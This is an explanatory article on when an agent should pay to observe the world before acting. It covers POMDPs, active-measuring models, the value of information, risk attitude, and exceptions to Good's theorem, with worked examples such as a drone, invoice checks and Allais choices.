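# When an agent should pay to observe before it acts

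## What does it mean for an agent to pay for an observation?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal, such as a robot, a doctor or a trading program. Textbook agents usually see the state of the world without giving anything up, but real agents often have to use money, time or someone's patience to observe it. For example, a doctor orders a blood test, a city sends an inspector down a sewer, or a coding agent opens a file before writing the code that parses it. The agent has to decide whether the observation is worth what it uses up, or whether to act on what it already has reason to believe.

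*Robust Active Measuring under Model Uncertainty* (Krale, Simão and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a drone flying down a corridor. Wind pushes the drone off course, so its estimate of its position gets worse as it flies. An outside motion-capture system can send the drone its exact position, but every message uses some of the drone's limited bandwidth. The drone may hit the wall if it never requests its position, but constant requests waste bandwidth on stretches where a rough estimate would be enough.

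The cost can take other forms. *Reinforcement Learning with State Observation Costs* (Nam, Fleming and Brunskill, 2021) takes its main example from intensive care, where laboratory tests are accurate but burden both the patient and the hospital, so clinicians rightly avoid constant testing. In *Online Planning in POMDPs with State-Requests* (Avalos, Bargiacchi and colleagues, 2024), the costly source may be a human expert, or a surveillance camera that intrudes on the privacy of people in the crowd.

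### States, control actions and rewards

The usual starting point is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent that acts step by step and always knows the current state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the standard account. A state s describes everything about the world that affects what happens next, such as the drone's position. A control action a changes the state. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the state becomes s′ if the agent takes action a in state s, and it accounts for the effect of the wind. The reward R(s, a) is the expected immediate payoff of taking a in s.

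"Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action, but on nothing earlier. If the drone's drift also depends on its speed, the state has to include speed.

The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its rewards over time. Most models discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward twenty steps away is multiplied by about 0.36. Kaelbling and colleagues also interpret discounting as the agent behaving as if the run could end after any step with probability 1 − γ. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each situation.

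### Beliefs and how they change

If the agent can't observe the state directly, the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). After each control action a, the agent receives an observation o with probability O(o | s′, a), which depends on the action and the resulting state s′. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot that navigates an office building and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. It may be almost sure that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, but have no idea which floor it is on.

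Such an agent needs a belief b, a probability distribution over the states the world may be in. It needs the full distribution to tell how uncertain it is, and therefore when to gather more information. Storing only the most likely state would be simpler but would lose that uncertainty. If the agent computes its belief correctly, remembering more about past actions and observations would not improve its estimate of the present state.

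Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′ after the agent takes action a and receives observation o:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum over s gives the predicted probability of s′ by applying the transition probabilities to the old belief. The factor O(o | s′, a) then shifts probability toward the states that make the observation likely. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new belief add up to 1.

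An example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows both operations. Four cells lie in a row, and the third from the left is the goal. The agent can recognise the goal when it is there, but the other three cells look alike. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west. If the agent runs into the end of the row, it stays put. It is equally likely to start in any of the three cells that aren't the goal. It moves east and does not see the goal.

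| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (goal) | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief before the move | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Prediction after the move | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| Belief after seeing no goal | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |

The prediction for cell 2, for instance, is 0.333 × 0.9, because the agent can only get there by a successful move from cell 1. Seeing no goal rules out cell 3, and dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.667, gives the last row. After the agent moves east again and still sees no goal, the probability that it is in cell 4 rises to 0.736.

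The agent did not pay for that observation. A general POMDP can include paid observations too, but it does not separate them from other actions. Kaelbling and colleagues regard this as a strength, since nearly everything an agent does both changes the world and informs the agent. For example, a robot that stops to ask a question is delayed, and a robot that drives into a wall learns that the corridor was a dead end.

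### The active-measuring model

Work on costly observation usually gives up some of that generality and splits each decision in two. In an active-measuring POMDP the agent chooses a pair ⟨a, m⟩ at every step. The control action a changes the world. The measurement choice m is 1 if the agent pays to observe and 0 if it does not, and in the basic model it leaves the world untouched. Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023), in *Act-Then-Measure*, write a single step as follows:

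1. The world moves from s to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a).
2. The agent receives the true state s′ if m = 1, and an empty observation, written ⊥, if m = 0.
3. The agent's net reward for the step is R(s, a) − C(m), where C(0) = 0 and C(1) = c.

The agent aims to maximise the expected discounted sum of these net rewards. It acts blind when it picks its next control action based on its current belief without first paying for a measurement.

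Subtracting C(m) from R(s, a) only makes sense if both are in the same unit, so somebody has to decide, for example, how many laboratory tests a day of health is worth. In one test problem in *Act-Then-Measure*, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and each measurement subtracts 0.05, so twenty measurements cancel out the reward.

Bayes' rule gives the new belief for both values of m. When the agent does not pay, it receives ⊥ in every state, so the observation gives no information about the state and the new belief is just the prediction, b′(s′) = Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s). When it pays, the observation has probability 1 in the true state and 0 in all others, so the new belief assigns probability 1 to the true state.

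The test problem just mentioned, a version of "frozen lake", shows how fast a belief can spread. An agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it. Each move takes the agent one or two cells in its chosen direction, with equal probability. Suppose the agent starts from a known cell, far from any edge or hole, and keeps moving in the same direction without measuring. After one move it could be in either of two cells, with equal probability. After two moves there are three possible cells, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. After three there are four, and none has a probability above 0.375. A measurement at that point costs 0.05 and tells the agent exactly which cell it is in.

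A belief usually spreads when the agent doesn't observe, but not always. If every action has a single predictable result, an agent that starts from a known state never becomes uncertain and has no reason to observe. A belief can also spread and then narrow again, because without observations it drifts towards whatever the world tends to do in the long run. *Markov decision processes with observation costs* (Reisinger and Tam, 2023) works through a maintenance problem in which equipment wears out unseen. With the parameter used in the paper's illustration, the chance that the current setting is still right after n steps without inspection is 0.9^n. After seven steps the chance is 0.48, close to even odds. After thirty it is 0.04, so the agent is nearly certain that the setting is wrong.

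Exact measurements simplify the mathematics because the agent's belief depends only on the last state it measured and the control actions it has taken since. When measurements are noisy, earlier observations still matter. In the tiger problem, a classroom example in the *POMDP Tutorial*, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and the agent can pay 1 to listen before opening either. It hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. If the agent starts from even odds, one growl from the left raises the probability that the tiger is there to 0.85 and a second raises it to 0.97, but no number of growls raises it to 1.

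Researchers disagree about whether an agent that does not measure still sees its reward. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020) give the agent its reward at every step, whether or not it measures. In *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn (2023) argue that an agent that has not measured the state cannot know the reward either, and they withhold it. A visible reward can reveal information about the state. If the drone registers the penalty for hitting a wall, it learns something about its position without measuring, and the formula for the unmeasured step leaves that information out.

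### Before the action or after it

Papers also differ over when the measurement happens. In those by Avalos and colleagues and by Reisinger and Tam, the agent first decides whether to pay, sees the current state if it does, and then picks a control action. Under the joint convention, which the three steps above follow, the agent commits to a and m together, and a paid measurement shows the state that the control action has just produced. The paper by Nam and colleagues contains both conventions. Its abstract describes observing the state and then acting, but in its formal definition the agent sees the next state.

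The two conventions differ little when measurements are exact and the agent has no other source of information. Whether the agent buys a view of the next state now or waits one step and buys a view of the then-current state, it has the same knowledge when it chooses its next control action. But under the joint convention, the agent cannot measure before its first control action. It also pays one step earlier, so a fee of c corresponds to a fee of c/γ under the measure-first convention. With γ = 0.95, a fee of 0.05 becomes about 0.053.

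The gap widens when the agent also gets free signals. Suppose the drone has a crude sensor of its own. If it measures first, it can check the crude reading and pay for the exact position only when that reading looks alarming. Under the joint convention, it must decide whether to pay for the exact position before it sees the crude reading.

Discounting can also cause trouble. Avalos and colleagues point out that if a measurement takes up a full step like any other action, the discount factor makes this a different model. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by splitting each step into two halves, one for measuring and one for acting, and discounting each half by √γ.

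From here on, multi-step problems follow the joint convention unless a source uses a different one. When there is only one decision and one chance to observe, the only sensible order is to observe and then choose.

### The names in the literature

The same idea appears in environmental management, communications, medicine and machine learning, and Reisinger and Tam list "optimal inspections", "costly observations" and "controllable observations" among its names. Machine learning researchers have added several more. The 2020 paper by Bellinger and colleagues, which supplied the word "active", allows several kinds of measurement with different costs. For example, a doctor can look at a skin blemish in the consulting room or send a sample to a laboratory. Nam and colleagues coined "action-contingent noiselessly observable MDP", or ACNO-MDP, for the case in which a paid measurement reveals the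 state exactly. Some later papers shorten it to AC-NOMDP.

| Name | What a paid measurement shows | Price | Side effects | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active-measure MDP | Possibly noisy in the definition, exact in most of the work | A fee for each kind of measurement | None | Joint |
| ACNO-MDP | The exact state | A fee known in advance, which may vary with state and action | None | Joint |
| POMDP with state requests | The exact state, on top of free noisy signals | A fixed fee | None | Measure first |
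| Observation cost model | The exact state | A fixed fee | None on the state, but an agent that does not pay must repeat its last action | Measure first |
| Actively observable MDP | The exact state, on top of free signals | No immediate fee | Measuring can make later states worse | Measure first |

The last two rows differ most from the basic model. In the observation cost model of Reisinger and Tam, an agent that skips the measurement cannot choose a new control action, so it pays for the chance to change its action as well as for the information. That suits a patient whose doctor adjusts the dose only at a check-up. It would suit the drone badly, since the drone can steer without taking a measurement.

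Gao and colleagues object to modeling the burden of observation as a fee. They consider a health app that sends its users short surveys about their mood. A survey costs the app almost nothing at the time, but frequent surveys wear people out, and tired users stop responding to the advice the surveys were meant to improve. A fixed c charged at the time of the survey doesn't capture this harm, which depends on what happens to the user afterwards. Their actively observable MDP therefore drops the fee and lets the measurement change the transition probabilities. The model no longer separates changing the world from learning about it, but that tradeoff seems worthwhile for measurements of people.

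*Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025) covers a related case in which control actions trigger the observations, so the agent cannot hold its action fixed and decide separately whether to observe.

### Two reasons to measure

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent knows the transition probabilities. If it doesn't, measuring the state helps it learn how its actions affect the world, as well as choose its next control action. In *Act-Then-Measure*, Krale and colleagues call measurements exploratory when they serve the first purpose and exploitative when they serve the second.

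The drone only needs to know its current position to choose a good action now, but to learn how far a gust carries it, it needs to know its position both before and after the gust. A single position fix after a long stretch without observations therefore gives it little information about any one gust. For this reason, the algorithm in *Act-Then-Measure* makes exploratory measurements only when the agent is already certain of its current state.

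Gao and colleagues point out that when transitions are random, an agent may still need to measure after it has learned the transition probabilities completely. On the slippery ice, an agent can know that half its moves carry it two cells without knowing whether the last one did. Where every action has one fixed result, measuring that result once for each action in each state teaches the agent everything about the transitions, and it can then work out its position without measuring again.

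The value of information, the standard measure of a single observation's worth, counts only how much the observation improves the current decision. An agent that relies on this measure alone in an unfamiliar world will tend to observe too little, because it ignores how what it learns could improve later decisions.

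## When is a single observation worth its price?

Suppose an agent has one decision to make and can make one observation first. For example, a bookkeeping agent is about to pay an invoice and is 90% sure that it has the right account number. Paying the right account earns 1, paying the wrong account loses 4, and not paying earns 0. The agent can send the payment now, or it can first pay to check the account.

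If the agent acts without checking the account, sending the money has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5. Not sending has a utility of 0, so the agent sends. Now suppose a check would show for certain whether the account is right. With probability 0.9 it is right, and the agent sends the money and gets 1. Otherwise it keeps the money and gets 0. Before the agent sees the result, its expected utility is therefore 0.9, so perfect information about the account is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

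For the general formula, let U(a, s) be the utility of taking action a when the state is s, and let E be the average over states under the agent's belief. The value of perfect information is:

E[maxₐ U(a, s)] − maxₐ E[U(a, s)]

In the term left of the minus sign, the agent sees the state and then picks the best action for it, while in the term on the right it has to pick a single action for all the states it considers possible. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) calls this difference the cost of uncertainty, because it is also what the agent loses by not knowing the state.

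The agent should pay for an observation if and only if its value exceeds its cost c. If the perfect check costs 0.3, the agent should buy it. If it costs 0.5, the agent should send the payment unchecked and accept a one in ten chance of losing 4. No check is worth more than the perfect one, which is worth 0.4 here, so if every possible check costs more than that, the agent can stop looking for one.

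### Checks that make mistakes

Most real checks are imperfect. Suppose the available check catches 80% of wrong accounts but also flags 10% of right ones. Bayes' rule gives the agent's belief after each result:

| Result | Probability | Chance the account is right | Expected utility of sending | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 0.17 | 0.53 | −1.35 | Don't send |
| No flag | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.88 | Send |

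With the check, the agent can expect 0.17 × 0 + 0.83 × 0.88 = 0.73. Acting blind gives 0.5, so the check is worth 0.23. Counting the payments it stops gives the same number. The check stops a wrong payment with probability 0.08, which saves 4, and a right payment with probability 0.09, which forgoes 1, so the net gain is 0.08 × 4 − 0.09 × 1 = 0.23.

Bergemann and Ottaviani (2022), in *Information markets and nonmarkets*, give the general formula. If b(s) is the agent's belief and Pr(o | s) is the chance of result o in state s, the value of a noisy observation, also called the value of sample information, is:

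Σₒ maxₐ Σₛ b(s) Pr(o | s) U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ b(s) U(a, s)

To value an observation, the agent finds the best action for each possible result, averages what those actions are expected to earn, weighted by the probability of each result, and subtracts what it would expect to earn without observing. It does this before observing, so it needs to know how often the observation is wrong but not what it will show. The value is never negative, because an agent that can ignore a free observation never expects to lose by receiving it.

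Bergemann and Ottaviani credit this formulation to the statisticians Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, but the idea is older. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) traces it to a 1931 paper by the philosopher Janina Hosiasson and notes that Frank Ramsey, David Blackwell and I. J. Good independently gave the same definition.

The check is valuable only when it raises a flag, because without one the agent sends the payment, as it would have done anyway. A flag appears 17% of the time and saves the agent an expected 1.35, so the check's value is again 0.17 × 1.35, or about 0.23. An agent that follows the rule will therefore often pay for checks that don't change what it does, but that alone doesn't make them bad purchases.

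### Why a fixed confidence threshold is the wrong rule

The value of a check depends on the loss from a mistake as well as the agent's confidence, so the agent shouldn't decide by confidence alone. Suppose it is 99% sure of the account and a wrong payment would lose 40. Paying without checking has an expected value of 0.99 − 0.01 × 40 = 0.59, and perfect information raises that to 0.99, so perfect information is again worth 0.4. The imperfect check is worth 0.22, almost the same as before. The agent should pay about as much for a check in both cases, but if it checked only when its confidence was below 95%, it would check the first payment and skip the second.

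Raising the threshold to 99.5% doesn't fix this. The agent would then check the payment with 40 at stake, but it would also check every payment where it is 99% sure and only 4 is at stake. Even perfect information is worth only 0.04 for those payments. The table gives the value of both kinds of check at several levels of confidence.

| Chance the account is right | Perfect check, loss of 4 | Imperfect check, loss of 4 | Perfect check, loss of 40 | Imperfect check, loss of 40 |
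|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

Perfect information is worth most when the agent is indifferent between sending and not sending, not when it is most uncertain, at 50%. The agent is indifferent at 80% with a loss of 4, and at about 97.6% with a loss of 40. Bleichrodt, Crainich and colleagues (2020), in *Risk aversion and the value of diagnostic tests*, find the same pattern in medicine. The value of a perfect test rises with the probability of disease until the patient would accept treatment without a test, and then falls.

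The calculation is sensitive to errors in the agent's confidence. If the agent would otherwise send the payment without checking, a perfect check is worth the probability that the account is wrong multiplied by the loss. An agent that is 99% sure the account is right, but is correct only 90% of the time in such cases, underestimates the value of a perfect check by a factor of ten.

### Observations that cannot change the choice

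The imperfect check is worth exactly 0 when the agent is 99% sure and the loss is 4, because the agent would send the payment whatever the check showed. A flag would lower the agent's confidence to about 93%, but sending is the better choice at any confidence above 80%. De Lara and Gossner (2019) prove in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* that, in general, an observation has positive value if and only if there is some chance that it will make a previously optimal action suboptimal.

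The reason is clear from a graph with the agent's confidence that the account is right on the horizontal axis and expected utility on the vertical axis. Each action gives a straight line, because expected utility is a weighted average of payoffs. Not sending gives a flat line at 0. Sending gives a line that climbs from −4 at 0% confidence to 1 at 100%, crossing 0 at 80%. The agent chooses the action with the higher line, so its best expected utility is flat up to 80% and then climbs. The maximum of several straight lines can only bend upwards, so the best expected utility is convex in the agent's confidence.

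An observation splits the agent's belief into several possible new beliefs that average out to the old one. The imperfect check splits 90% into 53% and 98%. A straight line between those two points on the graph has a height of 0.73 at 90%, which is what the agent can expect with the check. The graph itself has a height of 0.5 there, so the check is worth the difference, 0.23. A perfect check splits the belief into 0% and 100%, which gives a line with a height of 0.9 at 90%. If every new belief falls on the same straight piece of the graph, the line runs along the graph and the check is worth nothing.

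A weak check can be worthless even when a stronger one is worth a lot. Suppose the agent is 90% sure the account is right, the loss is 4, and the check flags 10% of right accounts. If the check catches fewer than 22.5% of wrong accounts, the agent should send the payment even after a flag, so the check is worth nothing. Above that level, each extra percentage point adds 0.004 to its value. Someone who tried a weak check and found it useless could wrongly conclude that checking isn't worthwhile.

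De Lara and Gossner work out what a little information is worth to someone deciding how much insurance to buy. She learns that her probability of a loss is higher or lower than she thought by a small amount ε, with equal chances. If she is clearly better off uninsured, this information is worth nothing when ε is small enough. If she is on the verge of buying insurance, its value is proportional to ε. If she is already insured, she adjusts her cover slightly, and the value is roughly proportional to ε².

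In 1984, Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that a small amount of information can be worthless, and economists have since debated how generally this holds. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that it depends on the form the information takes. If the agent can choose the most useful form for each amount, even a very small amount has some value. In the payment example, a check that gives a perfectly accurate result one time in a hundred, and otherwise returns nothing, is worth 0.004 because that result is decisive. A vague check that always returns something may never change what the agent does.

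### Why bits are not a price

An observation can also be measured by how much uncertainty it removes. In information theory, the uncertainty of a belief is its entropy, −Σₛ b(s) log₂ b(s), measured in bits. An agent that is 50% sure of the account has 1 bit of uncertainty, and an agent that is 90% sure has 0.47 bits. The observation expected to remove the most bits for its cost is not necessarily the one that most improves the agent's decision.

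In *Information Value Theory* (1966), the decision analyst Ronald Howard argued that no theory based on probabilities alone, without consequences, can measure how much an uncertainty matters to someone making a decision. The information measure that Claude Shannon developed for communication depends only on probabilities. If you are as likely to lose all your money on the stock market as to have whale steak for supper, news of either event carries the same amount of information by Shannon's measure.

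His main example is a company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The company knows only that its own costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. Without more information, its best bid is 1.25, with an expected profit of 0.281. If it learns its costs, it can adjust its bid a little, and its expected profit rises to 0.292. If it learns the lowest rival bid instead, it can bid just below that whenever that bid is above its expected costs of 0.5, and its expected profit rises to 0.563.

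Learning the rival's bid is worth 27 times as much as learning the company's own costs, though the two remove similar amounts of uncertainty. Learning the bid to the nearest hundredth removes about 7.6 bits, and learning the costs to the nearest hundredth removes about 6.6.

In the payment example, the agent might not know which of 1,024 equally likely bank branches holds the account. Finding out would remove 10 bits of uncertainty, but the information is worth nothing if the branch is unrelated to whether the account is right. The imperfect check removes only 0.16 bits on average but is worth 0.23. When the agent is 99% sure with 40 at stake, a perfect check removes 0.08 bits but is worth 0.4.

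Some of the most useful results increase entropy. A flag on the first payment is the only result that saves the agent any money, but it takes the agent from 90% sure to 53% sure, which raises the entropy from 0.47 bits to almost 1 bit.

The value of an observation doesn't depend only on how far it moves the agent's belief. Frankel and Kamenica consider an agent that should act if it is more than 50% sure of something. Suppose acting earns 0.5 if the agent is right and loses 0.5 if it is wrong, while doing nothing earns 0. News that moves the agent from 49% to 90% is worth 0.4 because it leads the agent to act, but news that moves it from 51% to 90% is worth nothing because the agent would have acted anyway.

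Entropy is the right measure for some decisions. One is Shannon's problem of choosing a code that keeps messages short. Another is reporting a probability and receiving a score equal to the logarithm of the probability given to what happens. Under that score, an agent that gives probability 0 to an event that then happens loses an infinite amount. Frankel and Kamenica prove that entropy never equals the value of perfect information in a decision where all payoffs are finite. The payment example and most practical choices are decisions of this kind.

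For two possible states, entropy is a weighted sum of the value of perfect information over many two-action decisions. These decisions have different thresholds for acting, and thresholds near 0% and 100% get extra weight. This gives entropy some appeal for an agent that is gathering information before it knows what decision it will face. Once it knows the decision, it should use the payoffs instead.

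### Risk attitude and the highest acceptable price

So far the agent has cared only about its average payoff, so the most it should pay for an observation was the expected gain. This no longer holds if the payoffs are money and the agent is risk-averse, meaning that it would accept a lower average payoff to avoid a large loss. Its utility function U then flattens as it gets richer. The gain in expected utility is no longer an amount of money, so the agent has to work out the highest acceptable price separately.

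This buying price is the amount B that makes the agent indifferent between buying the observation and acting blind:

E[U(payoff with the observation − B)] = E[U(payoff without it)]

Each payoff is what the agent gets from the best choice available in that situation. The price goes inside the utility function because the agent pays it whatever the outcome. If U is linear, B can be moved outside the average and equals the expected gain in money.

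A common choice for a risk-averse agent is exponential utility, U(x) = 1 − e^(−x/ρ), where ρ is the agent's risk tolerance. A lower ρ means more aversion to risk. For the payment with a loss of 4 and a 90% chance of the right account, the most the agent should pay for a perfect check is:

| Risk attitude | Choice without a check | Highest acceptable price |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Send | 0.40 |
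| ρ = 5 | Send | 0.68 |
| ρ = 2 | Don't send | 0.87 |
| ρ = 1 | Don't send | 0.84 |

As an agent becomes more risk-averse, the most it will pay for the check first rises and then falls. While it would still send the payment blind, the check protects it from the loss of 4, and it will pay more for that protection as its risk aversion grows. Once it would no longer send blind, it has a safe 0 without the check. The check then offers a chance of earning 1, but the agent must pay for it even if the account turns out to be wrong, so further risk aversion lowers the amount it will pay.

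In *Effects of Risk Aversion on the Value of Information*, Abbas, Bakır and colleagues (2013) study agents deciding whether to accept an uncertain investment. Among agents that would accept it without further information, the more risk-averse pay more for perfect information, though this result can fail if the information is only partial. Among agents that would refuse it, the more risk-averse pay less for perfect information. In medicine, Bleichrodt and colleagues find that risk aversion raises the value of a perfect test when the disease is unlikely and lowers it when the disease is likely. If the disease is unlikely, the patient would otherwise go untreated, so the test protects against the worst outcome, which is being ill without treatment. If it is likely, the patient would be treated anyway, so the test mainly spares healthy patients the side effects, which improves an outcome that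 was already good.

Risk attitude can also change which observation looks most valuable. In *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* (2025), Abbas and Hazen describe two departments of one organisation that share an exponential utility function. The first can do nothing or take a gamble with equal chances of winning or losing $1,000. The second can take a sure $1,000 or a gamble with a 90% chance of winning $2,000 and a 10% chance of losing $2,000. Each could pay to learn the outcome of its gamble in advance.

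With a risk tolerance of $3,000, the information raises expected utility by 0.142 in the first department and 0.123 in the second, but the first should pay at most about $460 for it and the second about $620. The second department can already expect to do well, so it is on a flatter part of the utility curve, where the same gain in utility takes more dollars. An organisation that compared departments by their gains in expected utility would spend its money on the wrong department. Abbas and Hazen recommend comparing buying prices instead, meaning the most each department should pay. If the departments' payoffs are independent and utility is linear or exponential, the price a department calculates for itself is also right for the whole organisation.

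With other utility functions, the two measures can disagree even within a single decision. In *Lottery Acquisition versus Information Acquisition*, Hazen and Sounderpandian (1999) show that an agent that follows expected utility theory can prefer observation A to observation B when both are free, yet be willing to pay more for B. This can happen because paying for information leaves the agent poorer, which for most utility functions changes how averse it is to the remaining risks.

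These complications don't arise in the active-measuring model, which subtracts the fee from the reward, so the highest acceptable fee equals the expected gain. If the designer wants the agent to be especially careful about large losses, the designer has to build that caution into the rewards.

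## Can an observation be worth less than nothing?

A free check can't hurt the bookkeeping agent on average. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a general proof that making a free observation before choosing never lowers an agent's expected utility. As Pettigrew points out, Hosiasson had already proved this in 1931, and Ramsey's unpublished notes show that he knew it too.

Good's proof is valid, but its assumptions can fail. When they do, even a free observation can leave an agent worse off.

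### Good's theorem and what it assumes

The proof takes only a few lines. Let a* be the action the agent would choose if it acted blind. After seeing result o, the agent picks the action aₒ that has the highest expected utility given o, so for every result:

Σₛ b(s) Pr(o | s) U(aₒ, s) ≥ Σₛ b(s) Pr(o | s) U(a*, s)

When we add these inequalities over all results, the left side becomes the agent's expected utility if it observes first. On the right, the probabilities Pr(o | s) add up to 1 in every state, which leaves Σₛ b(s) U(a*, s), the expected utility of acting without observing. Observing first is therefore at least as good.

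In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that sets taxes to maximise total income. If it can pick the best tax scheme for each state of the country separately, the total can't be lower than under the best single national scheme.

The theorem is only about expectations, so true information can still mislead. In an example from Pettigrew, someone thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. She would stay in if she had to choose now. If she learns that it isn't raining, she goes out, and if it is windy she gets 6 instead of 8. But finding out whether it is raining raises her expected utility from 8 to 9.33, because she gains 6 if it is sunny and loses only 2 if it is windy.

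The proof uses four assumptions:

- The agent maximises expected utility both before and after the observation, and its preferences stay the same.
- It updates its belief by Bayes' rule, which philosophers call conditionalisation.
- The possible results exclude one another, and the agent can tell which one it got.
- The observation leaves the world unchanged, including what other people do.

Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's informal reason for the result: "the person is free to ignore the observation." In most of the exceptions below, the agent lacks that freedom. Either someone else reacts to what the agent knows, or the agent can predict that it will respond to the observation in a way it now wants to avoid.

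### When other people react

An agent can lose by becoming better informed if others know that it is better informed. Here is a version of a game by the economist Martin Osborne, which Wheeler discusses. The world is in one of two equally likely states. Player 1 can trust player 2 or play safe. Player 2 can share or try to grab everything, which works only if player 2 guesses the state correctly. Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

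| | Player 2 shares | Player 2 grabs, right guess | Player 2 grabs, wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 trusts | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 plays safe | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.75 | 1, 0 |

If neither player knows the state, a guess is right half the time. Grabbing then earns player 2 an average of 1.5 if player 1 trusts and 0.375 if player 1 plays safe. Sharing earns more in both cases (2 and 0.5), so player 2 shares, player 1 trusts, and both get 2.

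Now suppose player 2 learns the state, and player 1 knows that player 2 has learned it. Player 2 then always does better by grabbing than by sharing. Player 1 expects this and plays safe, so player 2 gets 0.75 instead of 2.

The same problem can shut down a market. In George Akerlof's example, people refuse to pay a good price for a used car because they know the dealer can tell which cars are bad. Warranties help restore trade, but it would also help if dealers knew no more about the cars than their customers do.

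Observing hurts player 2 only because player 1 knows about it. If player 2 could learn the state secretly, player 1 would still trust, and player 2 would get 3. The fourth assumption fails because player 1's move is part of the world that player 2 faces, and that move changes when player 1 knows that player 2 has looked.

The standard defence of Good's theorem is that apparent exceptions like this one leave out a loss caused by learning. Player 2 loses player 1's trust by getting the information, so the information was never free, and player 2 should count that loss as it would a fee. This is a good reply here because the loss is easy to identify and quantify. Osborne likewise holds that more information can hurt a player in a game but never someone who decides alone.

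### Beliefs that become vaguer

Wheeler rejects that view, using an example from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld in which an agent turns down free information even though nobody else is involved. The agent has imprecise probabilities, meaning that it gives some events a range instead of a single number. For instance, Wheeler would pay at most €10 for a ticket that pays €100 if Germany wins the next football World Cup, but he wouldn't sell one for less than €90. His probability that Germany wins therefore runs from 0.1 to 0.9.

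Someone is also about to toss a fair coin. Let F be the event that Germany wins and the coin lands heads, or that Germany doesn't win and the coin lands tails. The probability of F is exactly 0.5 whatever Germany's chances are, because the coin is fair and the toss is independent of the match. The agent must either bet on F, winning €1 if it happens and losing €1 if it doesn't, or pay €0.50 to get out of the bet. It follows a cautious rule and chooses the option whose lowest expected value over the whole range of probabilities is highest. The bet has an expected value of 0, which is better than losing €0.50, so the agent bets.

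If the agent sees the coin first and it lands heads, F happens only if Germany wins, so the probability of F runs from 0.1 to 0.9. The lowest expected value of the bet is then 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the agent pays the €0.50. The same thing happens if the coin lands tails. The agent knows this in advance, so it prefers not to see the coin. Statisticians use the term dilation when the range widens whatever the result.

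It is hard to find a hidden cost here, because nobody reacts to what the agent learns, and the coin and the football are unaffected. One could call the agent's own later choice a cost of learning, but if anything that makes information harmful counts as a cost, the theorem is true by definition and can no longer be used to decide when to look.

A better reply is that the loss comes from the agent's way of choosing. For any single probability that Germany wins, seeing the coin is worth at least 0. If that probability is 0.9, seeing the coin is worth €0.15, because the agent bets after heads and gets out after tails. Even an agent with the full range would lose nothing if it could commit beforehand to betting whatever the coin showed. It loses because it applies the cautious rule again after the toss. Ahmed and Salow note that some other rules for imprecise probabilities may preserve a weak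 form of the theorem.

### Other theories of rational choice

Good's theorem also covers the risk-averse agents in the last section, because an agent with a curved utility function still maximises expected utility. But some decision theorists think that expected utility theory leaves out a reasonable kind of caution. Their main evidence is a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. The choices involve a lottery with 100 tickets, and the table shows what each option pays in millions of dollars.

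| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer A to B, but they also prefer D to C, because D guarantees them a million. This combination violates expected utility theory. C and D are the same as A and B, except that both pay an extra million on tickets 12 to 100, so the extra million shouldn't affect the choice between C and D.

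Ahmed and Salow let the person find out for free, before choosing, whether the winning ticket is number 11 or lower. If it is higher, C and D pay the same. If it is 11 or lower, she chooses between a 10 in 11 chance of 5 million and a sure million. If she would gamble at that point, looking in effect gives her C. She prefers D now, so she would rather not look. If she would instead take the sure million, she has the same problem when choosing between A and B.

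Critics reply that a bookmaker could exploit someone with such preferences by charging her a dollar to withhold the information. She would then have paid for option D, which she could have had for free. Defenders answer that D was never really available for free to someone who would have switched to C after looking. They also doubt that people meet bookmakers who know their preferences this well.

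Ahmed and Salow don't take sides on whether the Allais preferences are rational. But they point out that critics can't simply appeal to the value of free evidence. A little evidence can push someone further from the truth, and that risk may be too high under a theory that gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

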